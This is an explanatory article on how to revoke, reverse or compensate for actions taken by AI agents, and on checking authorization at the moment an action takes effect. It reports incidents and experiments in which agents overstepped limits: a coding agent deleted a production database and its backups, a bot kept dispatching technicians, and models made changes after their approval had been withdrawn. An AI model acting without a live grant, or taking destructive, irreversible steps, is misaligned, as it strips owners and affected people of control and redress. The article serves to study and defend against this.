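# Revoking, reversing and compensating for actions taken by AI agents

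## What it means to take back an AI agent's action

An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Companies use agents to pay invoices, change records, deploy software and control machines. Each action has a basis, such as a manager's approval, a fact that made it appropriate, or a rule that allowed it. That basis can cease to hold while the agent is still working or long after it has finished. How to take back the action then depends on how far it has progressed. Sometimes a system can still stop it. Otherwise someone has to find out what the action caused, and then undo the effects, offset them or repair the harm.

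Parts of the problem are older than AI agents. Database researchers worked out in the 1980s how to cancel the effects of finished transactions, and the common law has rules for people who keep dealing with a representative whose authority has ended. Agents make the problem harder because they finish more work between human checks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents involving agents, including chatbots. In 60 of these, people could see that something was wrong but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect, and 54 of the 60 involved agents working largely on their own. In one, a coding agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS, along with every volume-level backup, in roughly nine seconds. Another category contains 42 incidents in which people could neither undo what had happened nor get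 it corrected or made good. The incidents come from two public repositories that draw on media reports, so the counts don't show how often such incidents happen.

### From instruction to effect

The model inside an agent cannot move money or change a file by itself. It proposes an action, and the software around it turns the proposal into a request that another system can execute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this software the harness. An action passes through up to six stages, from the instruction to the last consequence.

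An agent's action starts as a *proposal*. Given an instruction such as "pay what we owe this month", the model settles on one operation, such as transferring a certain sum to a certain account. The next stage is *authorization*, in which an authoritative source issues a grant, which is specific permission to carry out a specific action. An authoritative source is the person, institution or record that settles whether a permission or fact holds. A grant usually depends on premises, which are facts such as the validity of an invoice or the current version of a file. An agent can have a tool without a grant to use it, and a grant for one step does not cover the next. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) describe an agent that is allowed to read a document but has no authority to send it to anyone.

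At *dispatch*, the harness sends the request to the system that will carry it out, such as a bank, where it may wait in a queue. The receiving system then *commits*, which means it makes the effect durable. The commit point is the last moment at which a system can still prevent the effect. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* that the agent's authority must be valid at that moment, not just when the agent read the approval a few seconds or hours earlier. Human checks also need to happen before the commit point. Shi and DiFranzo note that a confirmation prompt that appears after the payment has gone out records consent too late.

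Some actions then need *settlement*, in which the institutions involved meet their obligations to one another. A bank transfer goes through this stage, but an edit to an internal file does not. At some point during settlement, the payment system will no longer undo the transfer on its own. The last stage is *reliance*, when other people and systems act on the result. For example, a supplier ships goods because the money arrived, or a colleague builds on the edited file. These downstream effects have their own commit points, and the agent may have no record of them.

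One instruction usually produces several actions, and these may be at different stages when someone gives the order to "cancel the task", which makes the order ambiguous. *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet* (Park and Siddique, 2026), an unfinished individual proposal to the body that sets internet standards, would require every protocol to define separately what revocation does to proposed, accepted, executing and completed tasks. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that people can often just discard a proposed task, but an accepted one may already have an entry in a durable queue. An executing task may have passed credentials on to other programs, and one that is about to complete may finish before an order to stop it takes effect.

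### How an action loses its basis

The simplest change is that someone withdraws the permission. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that prepares a software deployment before the approval service revokes the only approval. The software, its destination and its specification haven't changed, so a check of only those three things passes and the deployment goes ahead against the owner's policy. Withdrawing permission affects only later actions. Anything the agent committed before the withdrawal was authorized when it happened.

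Even if nobody has withdrawn permission for an action, the permission may rest on a fact that is false. The fact may have been true at approval and changed afterwards, as when someone rewrites a script after a user has approved running it. Or it may have been false all along, in which case the action never had the basis everybody thought it had.

The rule can also change. A company might lower a spending limit, or a regulator might ban a kind of transaction, while the approval and the facts stay the same. Whether the new rule covers actions already queued or finished depends on the rule, and rules often don't specify this.

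Such changes have caused failures in released products. Santos-Grueiro collected seventeen security advisories for three agent products (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code), describing flaws that have all since been fixed. In five, an approval still applied after something relevant had changed. In four of those, the change was to the approved thing or its surroundings, such as a rewritten script or a redirected file link. In the fifth, a queued action ran after an administrator had tightened the policy. In the other twelve, nothing changed after the approval, but the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the user could not see. Because the advisories were hand-picked, they show that these failures occur but not how common they are.

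The changes often happen together, since learning that a fact is false is a good reason to withdraw an approval. Their dates should still be kept separate, because the day a permission ended and the day from which a fact was false mark out different sets of past actions. Occasionally the basis for an action arrives late instead. *Mandato* (2026), a design for signed agent permissions, lets the person in charge later approve an action that the system had refused or referred upward. It adds the approval to the log without altering the earlier entry.

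### Why this is not ordinary failure

In an ordinary failure, a step does not complete. A connection drops, a tool crashes, or a job stops halfway with some of its changes made. Software engineers have dealt with such failures for decades. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones. If one of them does not complete, further transactions compensate for those that did.

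When an action loses its basis, every step may have succeeded, so there may be no error message to prompt a repair. Santos-Grueiro ran three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an established benchmark, and revoked the agent's permission to change the customer's account immediately before its first change. Four of the five models tested went ahead in all three tasks. The benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks every time because it compares only the final database with the expected one.

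The two problems can also occur together. Suppose a payment request times out and the manager then withdraws the approval. Zhou and Zhang point out that the withdrawal blocks a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first one went through. Until the bank answers, the company has to treat the money as possibly spent.

### Five responses

*Suspension* is a temporary halt while someone decides whether to continue, revoke or reverse. It doesn't require anyone to decide what went wrong, so it is the natural first step when the facts are unclear, but it delays work that may turn out to be fine. Park and Siddique ask that services be able to suspend a compromised agent quickly without deleting the record of what it did.

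*Revocation* withdraws permission for future effects but undoes nothing already done. It is sufficient before a request is dispatched, but its value falls quickly afterwards, because revoking an agent's credential does not by itself cancel a request that another service has accepted. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, an Australian telecommunications company's bot kept sending out field technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping it would not have recalled the technicians already on the road. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that revocation also ends an agent's actual authority, but at common law does not by itself end its *ostensible* authority, the appearance of authority that the principal (the person or company it acts for) has created. A third party who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation can still hold the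 principal to the bargain.

*Reversal* restores the exact earlier state. People tend to imagine this when they hear "undo", but it is possible less often than they think. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts agents' tool calls by how far they can be undone, sets three requirements for reversal. The prior state must be fully recorded, whoever restores it must already be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A private file with a saved copy can meet all three. A payment to another company normally fails the second, and a published message fails the third. Even a feasible reversal can do damage, because restoring this morning's version of a file erases whatever a colleague added at noon.

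*Compensation* is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it, such as a refund or a correction notice. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, a paper on databases, defines it precisely as undoing a transaction's effects according to their meaning, while aiming to leave intact the effects of other transactions that depended on it. The resulting state is consistent, but may differ from the one that would have existed if the original transaction had never happened. *Mnemosyne* (2026), a system for agent workflows, records each compensation as a new entry and keeps the original entry. Some effects cannot be offset, such as a recipient's knowledge of what a confidential document says.

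*Remediation* is the wider repair of harm to people and systems, including notice, correction, payment and changes that prevent a repeat. It matters most for people who never dealt with the agent. In another of Wang and colleagues' incidents, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and then could not restore the person's place. Fixing the booking system would still leave that person uninformed and at the back of the queue. Public documentation contains little about remediation. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and similar sources on agents and found clear descriptions of tool control in 40, of recovery in two and of a way for people to contest an action in one. Companies may have procedures they do not publish.

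The table sets the responses against the stage that an action has reached.

| Stage reached | Suspension | Revocation | Reversal | Compensation | Remediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal or authorization | Holds the action | Prevents the action | Nothing to restore | Nothing to offset | Fixing the cause of the mistake |
| Dispatch | Works if the receiving system can hold the request | Works if the receiving system checks again or cancels | Release of any reserved money or stock | Rarely needed | Fixing the cause; notice to the receiving party |
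| Commit | Holds later steps only | Prevents later steps only | Possible if all three requirements hold | Usually possible | Possible |
| Settlement | Holds later steps only | Prevents later steps only | Rare, since other parties must cooperate | Possible, for instance by refund | Possible |
| Reliance | Can limit further reliance, given notice | Can limit further reliance, given notice | Not possible once an outsider has acted; may erase colleagues' work | Often partial, and separate for each party | Usually necessary |

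### A duplicate invoice

Suppose a company buys parts from a supplier. At 10:00 a manager approves a $48,000 payment against an invoice, and an AI purchasing agent handles the remaining steps. This is close to current practice. In October 2026 Visa and two billing firms, BILL and Billtrust, announced a pilot in which AI agents start and complete approved invoice payments through suppliers' payment websites. *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) describes it as the first live pilot of its kind. The agents pay without human authentication, according to *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* (Business Standard, 2026).

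| Time | Event | Position at 10:07 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The manager approves the payment | Grant live until now |
| 10:01 | The agent updates the supplier's record in the company's accounts, entering the invoice as approved | Committed |
| 10:02 | The agent sends the payment, and the bank debits the company's account | Committed; settlement depends on the payment system |
| 10:03 | The agent tells the supplier's automated warehouse to ship goods in exchange | Order accepted |
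| 10:05 | A finance program copies the new figures from the supplier's record into the day's cash forecast | Downstream effect, absent from the agent's log |
| 10:06 | Warehouse robots begin moving pallets to the loading dock | Under way; the truck has not left |
| 10:07 | A clerk finds that the invoice duplicates one the company has already paid, and the manager withdraws the approval | Revocation recorded at the approval service |

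Nothing malfunctioned in those seven minutes. The agent had current permission for everything it did, and the bank and the warehouse carried out valid requests. But the premise that the company owed this money was false before the manager saw the invoice. The supplier and its warehouse have not heard about the withdrawal.

Can the withdrawal reach the warehouse before the truck leaves, and can the warehouse's software cancel an order it has already accepted? If the agent handed part of the job to another program, would that program stop too? Someone also has to discover that the cash forecast is wrong, although no entry in the agent's log points to it. The accounts department could restore the supplier's record to its state at 10:00 or keep the mistaken entry and add a correction, and an auditor might care which. If the transfer has settled, does the supplier have to return the $48,000, and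 how long may that take? The pallets belong to another company, so the manager may not have the authority to halt the robots. It is also unclear who would pay for the wasted work if the robots stop, or for the return journey if the truck has left.

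## Withdrawing permission from an agent and the work it has started

When the manager withdraws the approval at 10:07, shutting down the purchasing agent would end only that program. It wouldn't recall the shipping order, which the supplier's warehouse already has, or stop a second payment that the agent had scheduled for the afternoon.

During a long task, an agent may give a sub-agent its own credential, put a message in a queue, schedule a job for midnight, or reserve stock that a supplier will later turn into an order. Zhu and Wang call the credential, message, job and reservation *carriers*, meaning objects that can preserve, pass on or use authority. Their list also includes retry records and webhooks, which are addresses that another service contacts automatically when something happens. Many carriers keep working after the original agent has stopped. Zhou and Zhang add that a delegated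 agent can keep working after its parent has changed the plan.

### What a stop signal proves

An operator who wants to stop an agent will usually send a cancellation, end the process and revoke the agent's token, a string that software presents in place of a password. Zhu and Wang describe a case in which the operator receives confirmation of all three and the work still goes ahead. The agent had made a reservation with a provider and put a message in a durable queue. The queue accepted the message before the operator acted, so a remote worker can still pick it up and complete the reservation.

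The table follows their comparison of the three confirmations.

| Confirmation | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledgement | A service accepted the request to cancel, or tried to carry it out | Whether the work has stopped, and whether sub-tasks, prepared operations or forwarded messages can still take effect |
| Process exit | One program has ended | Remote tasks, credentials, scheduled jobs, queued messages and reservations |
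| OAuth token revocation | The issuer no longer accepts one named token | Tokens derived from it, cached answers, work that another service has already accepted, and actions that don't depend on the token |

All three steps are worth taking because each one shuts something off, but the confirmation doesn't show that everything else the agent started has stopped. Zhu and Wang cite an earlier study of agent frameworks, *Stop Means Stop*, which found work that continued after cancellations and timeouts.

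### Cancellation in MCP and A2A

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its current version, dated July 28, 2026, has separate cancellation rules for ordinary requests and longer jobs.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) covers ordinary requests. To cancel one, the client (the software on the agent's side) sends a notification that identifies the request. Over a web connection, it closes the response stream instead, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. The server should then stop work and send no response, but it may ignore the notification if it doesn't recognize the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. The client should ignore any response that arrives late.

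These rules suit a search query better than a payment. If the server doesn't respond, the payment may or may not have gone through, and a client that discards late responses may lose the only message showing that the money was sent. A harness that handles payments would do better to log those responses, even if the agent never sees them.

The July release of Model Context Protocol (2026) moved longer jobs, called tasks, out of the experimental core into an extension. The server answers the original request with an identifier, which the client uses to check progress. Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* requires a client that wants to stop a task to send a dedicated cancellation request instead of the ordinary notification. The server must acknowledge the request but is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as working after the acknowledgement, and it may end as completed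 if the work finished first.

The client may also delete everything it holds about the task as soon as it has sent the cancellation. This would be unwise for a payment, because the client needs the task's identifier to find out what happened. It should keep checking the task's status until that status is final. A status of "cancelled" means only that the request did not run to completion, and some of its steps may already have taken effect.

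The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to each other. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is at version 1.0.0, which MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still listed as the supported version in November. Here too the server attempts to cancel a task but does not guarantee success, because the task may have finished or the server may not support cancellation at that stage. Cancellation is idempotent, so an operator unsure whether the first request arrived can safely send another. However, if the server has already cancelled the task and deleted its record, the second request may produce a "task not found" error, and an operator who missed the first reply cannot tell from this error alone that the cancellation worked. Google Cloud's *Method*, the documentation for one A2A service, states that after a supported cancellation the client should expect no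 more updates about the task, but this does not guarantee that the task will have no further effects.

Zhu and Wang accept this caution because a remote service may already have passed an irreversible point. They treat the acknowledgement as one piece of evidence among several.

### How long a withdrawn permission stays usable

Revoking a token changes a record at the issuer. Whether this has any effect elsewhere depends on how the receiving service checks tokens. Some services verify the token's signature and expiry time locally. This is fast and works while the issuer is offline, but the service will accept a revoked token until it expires unless it receives separate notice of the revocation. Other services check with the issuer that the token is still valid, and often cache the result for a few minutes to avoid repeating the check.

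The longest a withdrawn permission can stay usable depends on how the service checks tokens. If the service checks them itself, the limit is the token's lifetime plus any clock difference the service tolerates. If it asks the issuer, the limit is the time a revocation takes to reach all the issuer's servers plus the time the service caches the answer, unless the token expires sooner.

As an invented example, suppose tokens last 60 minutes, services allow for a clock difference of 2 minutes, a revocation takes 30 seconds to spread, and a cached answer lasts 5 minutes. In the worst case, the issuer issues a token just before the withdrawal, and a service that checks tokens itself accepts it for another 62 minutes. A service that checks with the issuer accepts it for at most 5.5 minutes after the withdrawal. The table applies the same figures to a token issued to the purchasing agent at 10:00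 and revoked at 10:07.

| How the service checks the token | Latest time it accepts the token | Time after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the issuer every time | 10:07:30 | 30 seconds |
| Asks the issuer and caches the answer | 10:12:30 | 5.5 minutes |
| Checks signature and expiry by itself | 11:02 | 55 minutes |
| Checks by itself, and the token belongs to a sub-agent | 12:04 | 117 minutes |

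The last row assumes that the agent can exchange its token for a new 60-minute one for a sub-agent, at a service that doesn't check with the original issuer. If the exchange happens at 11:02, the last possible moment, the new token expires at 12:02 but works until 12:04 because of the two-minute tolerance. Each further level of delegation could add another 62 minutes. The company can prevent this by never letting a derived token outlast its parent, which brings the limit back to 11:02. It also has to revoke any refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent exchanges for new access tokens. Otherwise the agent can keep replacing the revoked token.

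If tokens last only five minutes, a service that checks them by itself stops accepting them within seven minutes. But an agent on an eight-hour job then needs 96 tokens, instead of eight one-hour tokens, and an issuer outage of more than a few minutes halts its work. Zhu and Wang count expiry as evidence that a permission has ended only if the clocks are trustworthy and the limits on clock differences and delays are stated.

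None of these limits applies if nobody checks the token again. Suppose a queue keeps messages for 24 hours and the worker that empties it runs each one without checking permission. An order that entered the queue at 10:06 could then run at any time until 10:06 the next morning, even if the token had expired or been revoked.

### Fences and delegation chains

A fence deals with the queue problem by checking permission at the system that produces the effect. The simplest fence compares version numbers. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that has permission to place an order under version 41 of its authority. While the order waits in a queue, the system lowers the agent's trading limit in response to new evidence, and the version becomes 42. When a worker tries to submit the order, the fence rejects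 it because its version number is out of date. The order can go ahead only if it is authorized again under version 42.

A fence works even if the agent, its sub-agents and the queue have not been notified of the change, because it depends only on the system where the effect would occur. Cancellation, by contrast, depends on the cooperation of whatever is doing the work. Shajari notes that the fence's check can run in the agent's harness, the queue worker or the target system, but can strictly prevent outdated actions only if it protects the point where the effect happens. Shajari tested the design only in trading, with a simulated broker.

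When agents have delegated work to other agents, a company also has to decide how far a withdrawal of permission should spread. The bluntest rule is to revoke everything that descends from the withdrawn permission, but this also stops shared agents that other people have good reason to use. VERA, a system that Zhou and Zhang survey, treats delegations as links in a graph. When someone withdraws a link, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path still supports it. This determines which agents may continue, but Zhu and Wang point out that it doesn't deal with messages and reservations that crossed the link before the withdrawal.

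Other designs make delegated authority easier to contain. Some tokens let each holder narrow the permissions it passes on but never widen them, which limits the damage a forgotten sub-agent can do but not how long it has to do it. In another design covered by Zhou and Zhang, called SUDP, a custodian holds the credentials. The user approves a described operation, and the custodian checks the approval and carries out the operation. The company can then withdraw an approval through the custodian, without tracking down copies of the credential across a chain of sub-agents. Withdrawing the approval does not stop an operation that the custodian has already sent.

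### Root-scoped quiescence

In September 2026 Zhu and Wang proposed a protocol that combines these measures and checks whether they have worked. Its name, *root-scoped quiescence*, refers to a state in which one original permission, the root, can no longer cause any new effect, while other work can carry on. The protocol needs a ledger that gives each permission a version number, called an epoch, and a manifest that lists every service, queue and effect-producing system that work done under the permission can reach.

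Suppose the permission is at epoch 7 when the manager withdraws it.

1. **Retire the epoch.** In one indivisible step, the ledger retires epoch 7, moves the counter to 8 and freezes both the manifest and the list of messages already sent under epoch 7. Moving the counter doesn't create a new permission. Someone would have to grant that separately.
2. **Freeze new grants.** The issuer now refuses to create, extend or delegate any authority under epoch 7. Work that already holds the old permission can still use it wherever there is no fence.
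3. **Find the dependent work.** The system looks up which permission each task, credential and message is actually using. Another permission that it could have used does not count.
4. **Install fences.** Each effect-producing system records its fence in the same ordered log as the requests it accepts, so every request falls clearly before or after the fence. The system refuses later requests under epoch 7. If it accepted one earlier that was still open at the withdrawal, or arrived between the withdrawal and the fence, it must issue a receipt.
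5. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message between services has a unique identifier. For each message sent under epoch 7, there must be exactly one record of what became of it, showing that the recipient accepted it, a fence refused it or it expired.
6. **Return a verdict.** A separate verifier examines the signed reports from all the systems and returns *quiescent*, *not quiescent* or *indeterminate*.

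Step 5 is necessary because two systems can each give an accurate report, but the reports can be misleading together. If the first system reports an empty outbox just before it sends a message containing an order, and the second reports an empty inbox just before the message arrives, neither report shows that the order is on its way. The protocol matches individual identifiers instead of totals because totals can balance by accident when one message goes missing and another appears twice.

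The verdict is "not quiescent" if the evidence shows that something can still act, such as an open task or an unanswered message. If it shows nothing like that, but a report is missing or two reports conflict, the verdict is "indeterminate". Neither verdict becomes "quiescent" just because time passes, so a provider that stays offline forever can block a certificate forever, even if nothing is left to stop.

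The verifier can certify a permission as "quiescent", meaning that it has no future effects, even if the company hasn't got its money back. If the bank had accepted the $48,000 payment before its fence was in place, the bank could record that fact and the verifier could still certify the permission. Recovering the money and notifying the supplier would be separate tasks.

### A worker with two permissions

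Zhu and Wang use a shared worker to show why deleting everything connected to a permission is a poor substitute for this accounting. Two permissions support the worker, and either is sufficient by itself. Suppose the worker books freight and can act for the purchasing manager under permission A or for the logistics manager under permission B. Under A, it has reserved a truck and queued a message that will confirm the booking. The purchasing manager then withdraws A.

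If the company deletes the worker, the logistics manager's bookings stop as well, although nobody has withdrawn B. If the company keeps the worker unchanged because B is still valid, the queued message confirms the truck that the worker reserved under A, even though A has been withdrawn.

The protocol avoids both errors by tracking permissions job by job. Work under B continues, but the truck booking has to end unless the system can move it from A to B, which Zhu and Wang call a *rebind*. To do this, the system makes a new authorization decision for the booking and checks that B is current and sufficient without A. It then replaces A with B in a single step and issues a single-use receipt. The operation must stay exactly the same, and its permitted effects cannot grow. Moving a job does not automatically move its sub-tasks. If a job needs both A and B, losing A ends its permission.

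The rebind handles withdrawn permissions better than false premises. Suppose two managers had independently approved the duplicate invoice. The ledger would show separate approvals, but both would rest on the same mistake, so moving the payment from one to the other would not correct it. The fresh authorization decision would catch the mistake only if it included a check of the invoice. A company that withdraws an approval because a fact was wrong therefore needs to look for other approvals that depend on that fact.

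### How the protocol performed

Zhu and Wang built a working version and ran it through 17 cases, all of which produced the outcome they had specified. In the most informative cases, a worker process had scheduled an effect before anyone intervened. The controller sent a cancellation, and the worker acknowledged it but then tried to produce the effect anyway.

| Controls in place | Cases | Late effect |
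|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and retired epoch, no fence | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancellation, retired epoch and fence | 2 | Refused in both |
| Retired epoch and fence, after a restart | 1 | Refused |
| Retired epoch and fence, request from a process with outdated records | 1 | Refused |

The worker had scheduled the same kind of effect each time, so the comparison shows that the fence caused the refusals. Retiring the epoch was not enough, because it stops the permission from spreading but doesn't stop work that already has it. Other cases covered the shared worker, unfinished work and missing evidence. A job that required both permissions but presented only B was correctly refused. Zhu and Wang also altered recorded runs in 44 ways and recalculated the digital fingerprints so that the records looked intact. A separately written checker rejected all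 44.

The authors built this small test suite for their own protocol. Everything ran locally, and the "effects" were inert records, with no real bank, queue service or agent platform. Zhu and Wang argued from definitions that process exit and token revocation are insufficient, without testing either. The results are good evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't show whether real providers would install fences or how often a company would get a useful verdict.

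The protocol also has a limit that the company cannot remove through better engineering. Some outside services offer no reliable way to ask about unfinished work, no fence, no enforced expiry and no final receipt. Two such services could look identical from outside while only one still held a live order, so no honest verifier could certify either. MCP and A2A both let a client ask for a task's status, but Zhu and Wang also require evidence about the sub-tasks it created and a fence, or a receipt showing how the task ended. If the supplier's warehouse accepts orders by a simple message and offers nothing else, the correct verdict at 10:07 is "indeterminate". The company would have to ask someone at the warehouse to hold the truck.

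## Checking permission at the moment an action takes effect

A fence that compares version numbers can detect that a permission is out of date, but not whether the permission ever covered this payment or whether the payment's invoice is still valid. The system needs a fuller check at the commit point to establish both.

### The gap between checking and acting

When a program checks a permission and then acts on it, something can change in between. Programmers call the resulting error a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. Agents widen the gap because they may plan, call other tools or wait for a person after reading an approval. In the invoice example, the approval is at 10:00 and the payment at 10:02. Rereading the approval at 10:01:59 would shrink the gap to a second without closing it. The gap closes only if the check and the effect form one indivisible step, which database engineers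 call atomic.

Many systems already check atomically that the target has not changed. A client sends the version number it last read, and the server applies the edit only if that number is still current. This prevents one person from overwriting another's work, but it doesn't stop an edit whose approval has been withdrawn. The approval is stored in a different service, and withdrawing it doesn't change the version number of the ticket, file or account. This is why the revoked deployment described earlier went through.

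Checking only the approval has the opposite problem, because an approval can remain valid after the data it applies to has changed. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes an agent session that reads a file and queues a change for approval. A second session then gets its own approval and saves a newer version. When the first session's change is approved, it can overwrite the newer version, although nobody revoked anything. Even recent information can be out of date. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes an operator who pauses a production line one millisecond after the decision to act on the line.

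Santos-Grueiro found that LangChain's approval software and the OpenHands development kit, both used to build agents, run an approved action without rereading the approval. In one LangChain test, five models chose their own tools, and an owner changed the approval or the ticket before the approved action ran. LangChain still applied all 28 pending changes, although they were no longer authorized. In matching runs, an added check blocked all 28. A more careful model could not have prevented this, because the software executed the changes before the model had another turn.

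### One complete justification

In July 2026 Santos-Grueiro proposed *commit-time authorization*, which requires the system that produces an effect to find, at the commit point, at least one complete and current justification for that exact effect. A justification has five parts.

| Part | Condition | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | An approval covers the effect, and nobody has withdrawn it | The manager's approval of the $48,000 payment |
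| Current premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The company owes the money |
| Completed dependencies | Steps that had to come first have finished | Any required fraud check is complete |
| Exact match | The request has the approved target, operation and contents | The same amount goes to the same account |
| Eligible path | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this line of work | The purchasing task is still running |

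Checking that an action exactly matches its approval catches failures that have nothing to do with timing. In twelve of the seventeen security advisories Santos-Grueiro examined, the approval had never covered the action, so a system that looked only for changes after approval would have missed them. In one of the twelve, a Claude Code user approved a plugin at a fixed version, but the product ran the newest code from a branch with the same name. The vendors classified four of the other five as time-of-check to time-of-use failures. Thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern one product, OpenClaw, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

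The rule can be written as a formula. Let $J$ be a justification with grant $g$, premises $P$, dependencies $O$, match $b$ and path $e$. Let $c$ be the exact effect, $\sigma$ the current state of the authoritative records, and $x$ the pair $(\sigma, c)$. The policy $\Pi$ lists the evidence that this kind of effect requires and who may supply it. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Valid}_\Pi(x,J) \equiv{} & \mathrm{Shape}_\Pi(J) \wedge \mathrm{Trusted}_\Pi(J) \wedge \mathrm{Coherent}(J) \\
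& \wedge \mathrm{Live}_\sigma(g,c) \wedge \mathrm{Current}_\sigma(P) \wedge \mathrm{Ready}_\sigma(O) \\
& \wedge \mathrm{Bound}(b,c) \wedge \mathrm{Eligible}_\sigma(e)
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". The first line requires that every part is present, comes from a source with the right to state it, and belongs to the same justification. The other two lines are the five conditions in the table. The effect may go ahead if at least one available justification passes:

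$$\mathrm{CTA}_\Pi(x,\mathcal{C}) \equiv \exists J \in \mathcal{C}.\ \mathrm{Valid}_\Pi(x,J)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of justifications attached to the request. If two managers have each approved a payment and one withdraws approval, the other's approval can still support the payment.

The agent may carry references to this evidence but cannot create or alter it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters even for a simple version number, using tests of database changes proposed by small open models. When the check relied on the version number the model had written down, unsafe changes got through in 4.9% of cases. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini gave a different number from the one it had seen, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version. When the software recorded the version itself, no unsafe changes got through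 in the same test.

Other controls can also change an action after it passes a check. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, considers a data-quality control that replaces a corrupted unit price in an order. The correction changes the order's value, so an earlier check against the spending limit no longer applies. Besanson proposes running every check again on the final version of the action, which works only if nothing relevant changes between those checks and execution.

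### Two approvals that nobody gave together

The requirement that all parts belong to one justification is easy to overlook. Suppose an agent wants to change the status of ticket 42. It gets approval 3 while the ticket is at version 7. Somebody then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The agent gets approval 4 for the change at version 8, but the approver later withdraws approval 4.

| Justification | Grant | Ticket version it names | Result at version 8 |
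|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Live | 7 | Invalid, because the ticket has changed |
| Approval 4 | Revoked | 8 | Invalid, because the approver withdrew it |
| Grant from approval 3, version from approval 4 | Live | 8 | Passes if the system checks each part separately |

A program that checks the parts separately finds a live grant and a current version number, so it changes the ticket. Both are genuine, but no approval still in force covers a change at version 8.

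Commit-time authorization avoids this by labeling each piece of evidence with an identifier for the justification it belongs to. The live grant and the current version number have different identifiers, so the system refuses the combination. When Santos-Grueiro removed the identifier comparison from the LangChain test, the system accepted the mixed justification.

Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that the full rule never accepts a change without a live grant given at the current version. The proof assumes that each identifier is unique and that each justification accurately records the version its approver saw. Mixed approvals are a flaw that designers can rule out in advance, but they are not a known cause of incidents, since none of the seventeen advisories involved them.

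### Reservations

An atomic check is straightforward when one service holds both the approval and the ticket. If separate services hold them, the ticket service can lock its own records but cannot stop the approval service from revoking the approval partway through the operation.

In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service checks the justification and issues a single-use *reservation* for one exact effect on one version of the ticket. The reservation has an expiry time and a number that nobody can use twice. The ticket service then uses up the reservation and makes the change in one atomic step. *Loop Engineering* (2026) applies a similar idea to code written by agents. A person's approval becomes a single-use receipt for one exact version, and any later change to the code invalidates it.

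Santos-Grueiro compared reservations with weaker checks in 300 runs with separate approval and ticket services. Checking only the ticket's version let changes through after the approval had been withdrawn. Rereading both services caught withdrawals that had already happened, but missed those that came just after the reread. Only reservations blocked the changes in both cases.

The drawback is that a reservation can remain usable after its approval is withdrawn. If it lasts $\tau$ seconds and each service's clock is within $\varepsilon$ seconds of a common time, the ticket service can still use it up to $\tau + 2\varepsilon$ seconds after issue. For a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the limit is 10.002 seconds. Revocation is therefore not immediate, but the delay is much shorter than with a cached token check, which can leave a withdrawn permission usable for minutes.

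Very short reservations may expire before anyone can use them. When sixteen workers shared one program, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds, because the typical delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds. Giving each worker its own process raised completion to over 95% when they worked on different tickets. When all sixteen tried to change the same ticket, only one could succeed, however long the reservations lasted, because its change moved the ticket to a new version and the other fifteen reservations were for the old one.

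### What models do when an approval changes

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents stop when they lose permission. He gave five models eighteen tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a relevant fact. In some runs the model was told nothing. In others it received a factual notice or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table counts the runs without any protection in place in which the model completed the task by making an unauthorized change.

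| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused some requests, so its results come from a selected set of runs.

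Models that were not told of a change usually went ahead. In many of these runs they had no way to discover the change, so the result is weak evidence about their willingness to obey. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible through the ordinary reading tools, and in those runs GPT, Sonnet, Gemma and Qwen each still made between 8 and 13 unauthorized changes.

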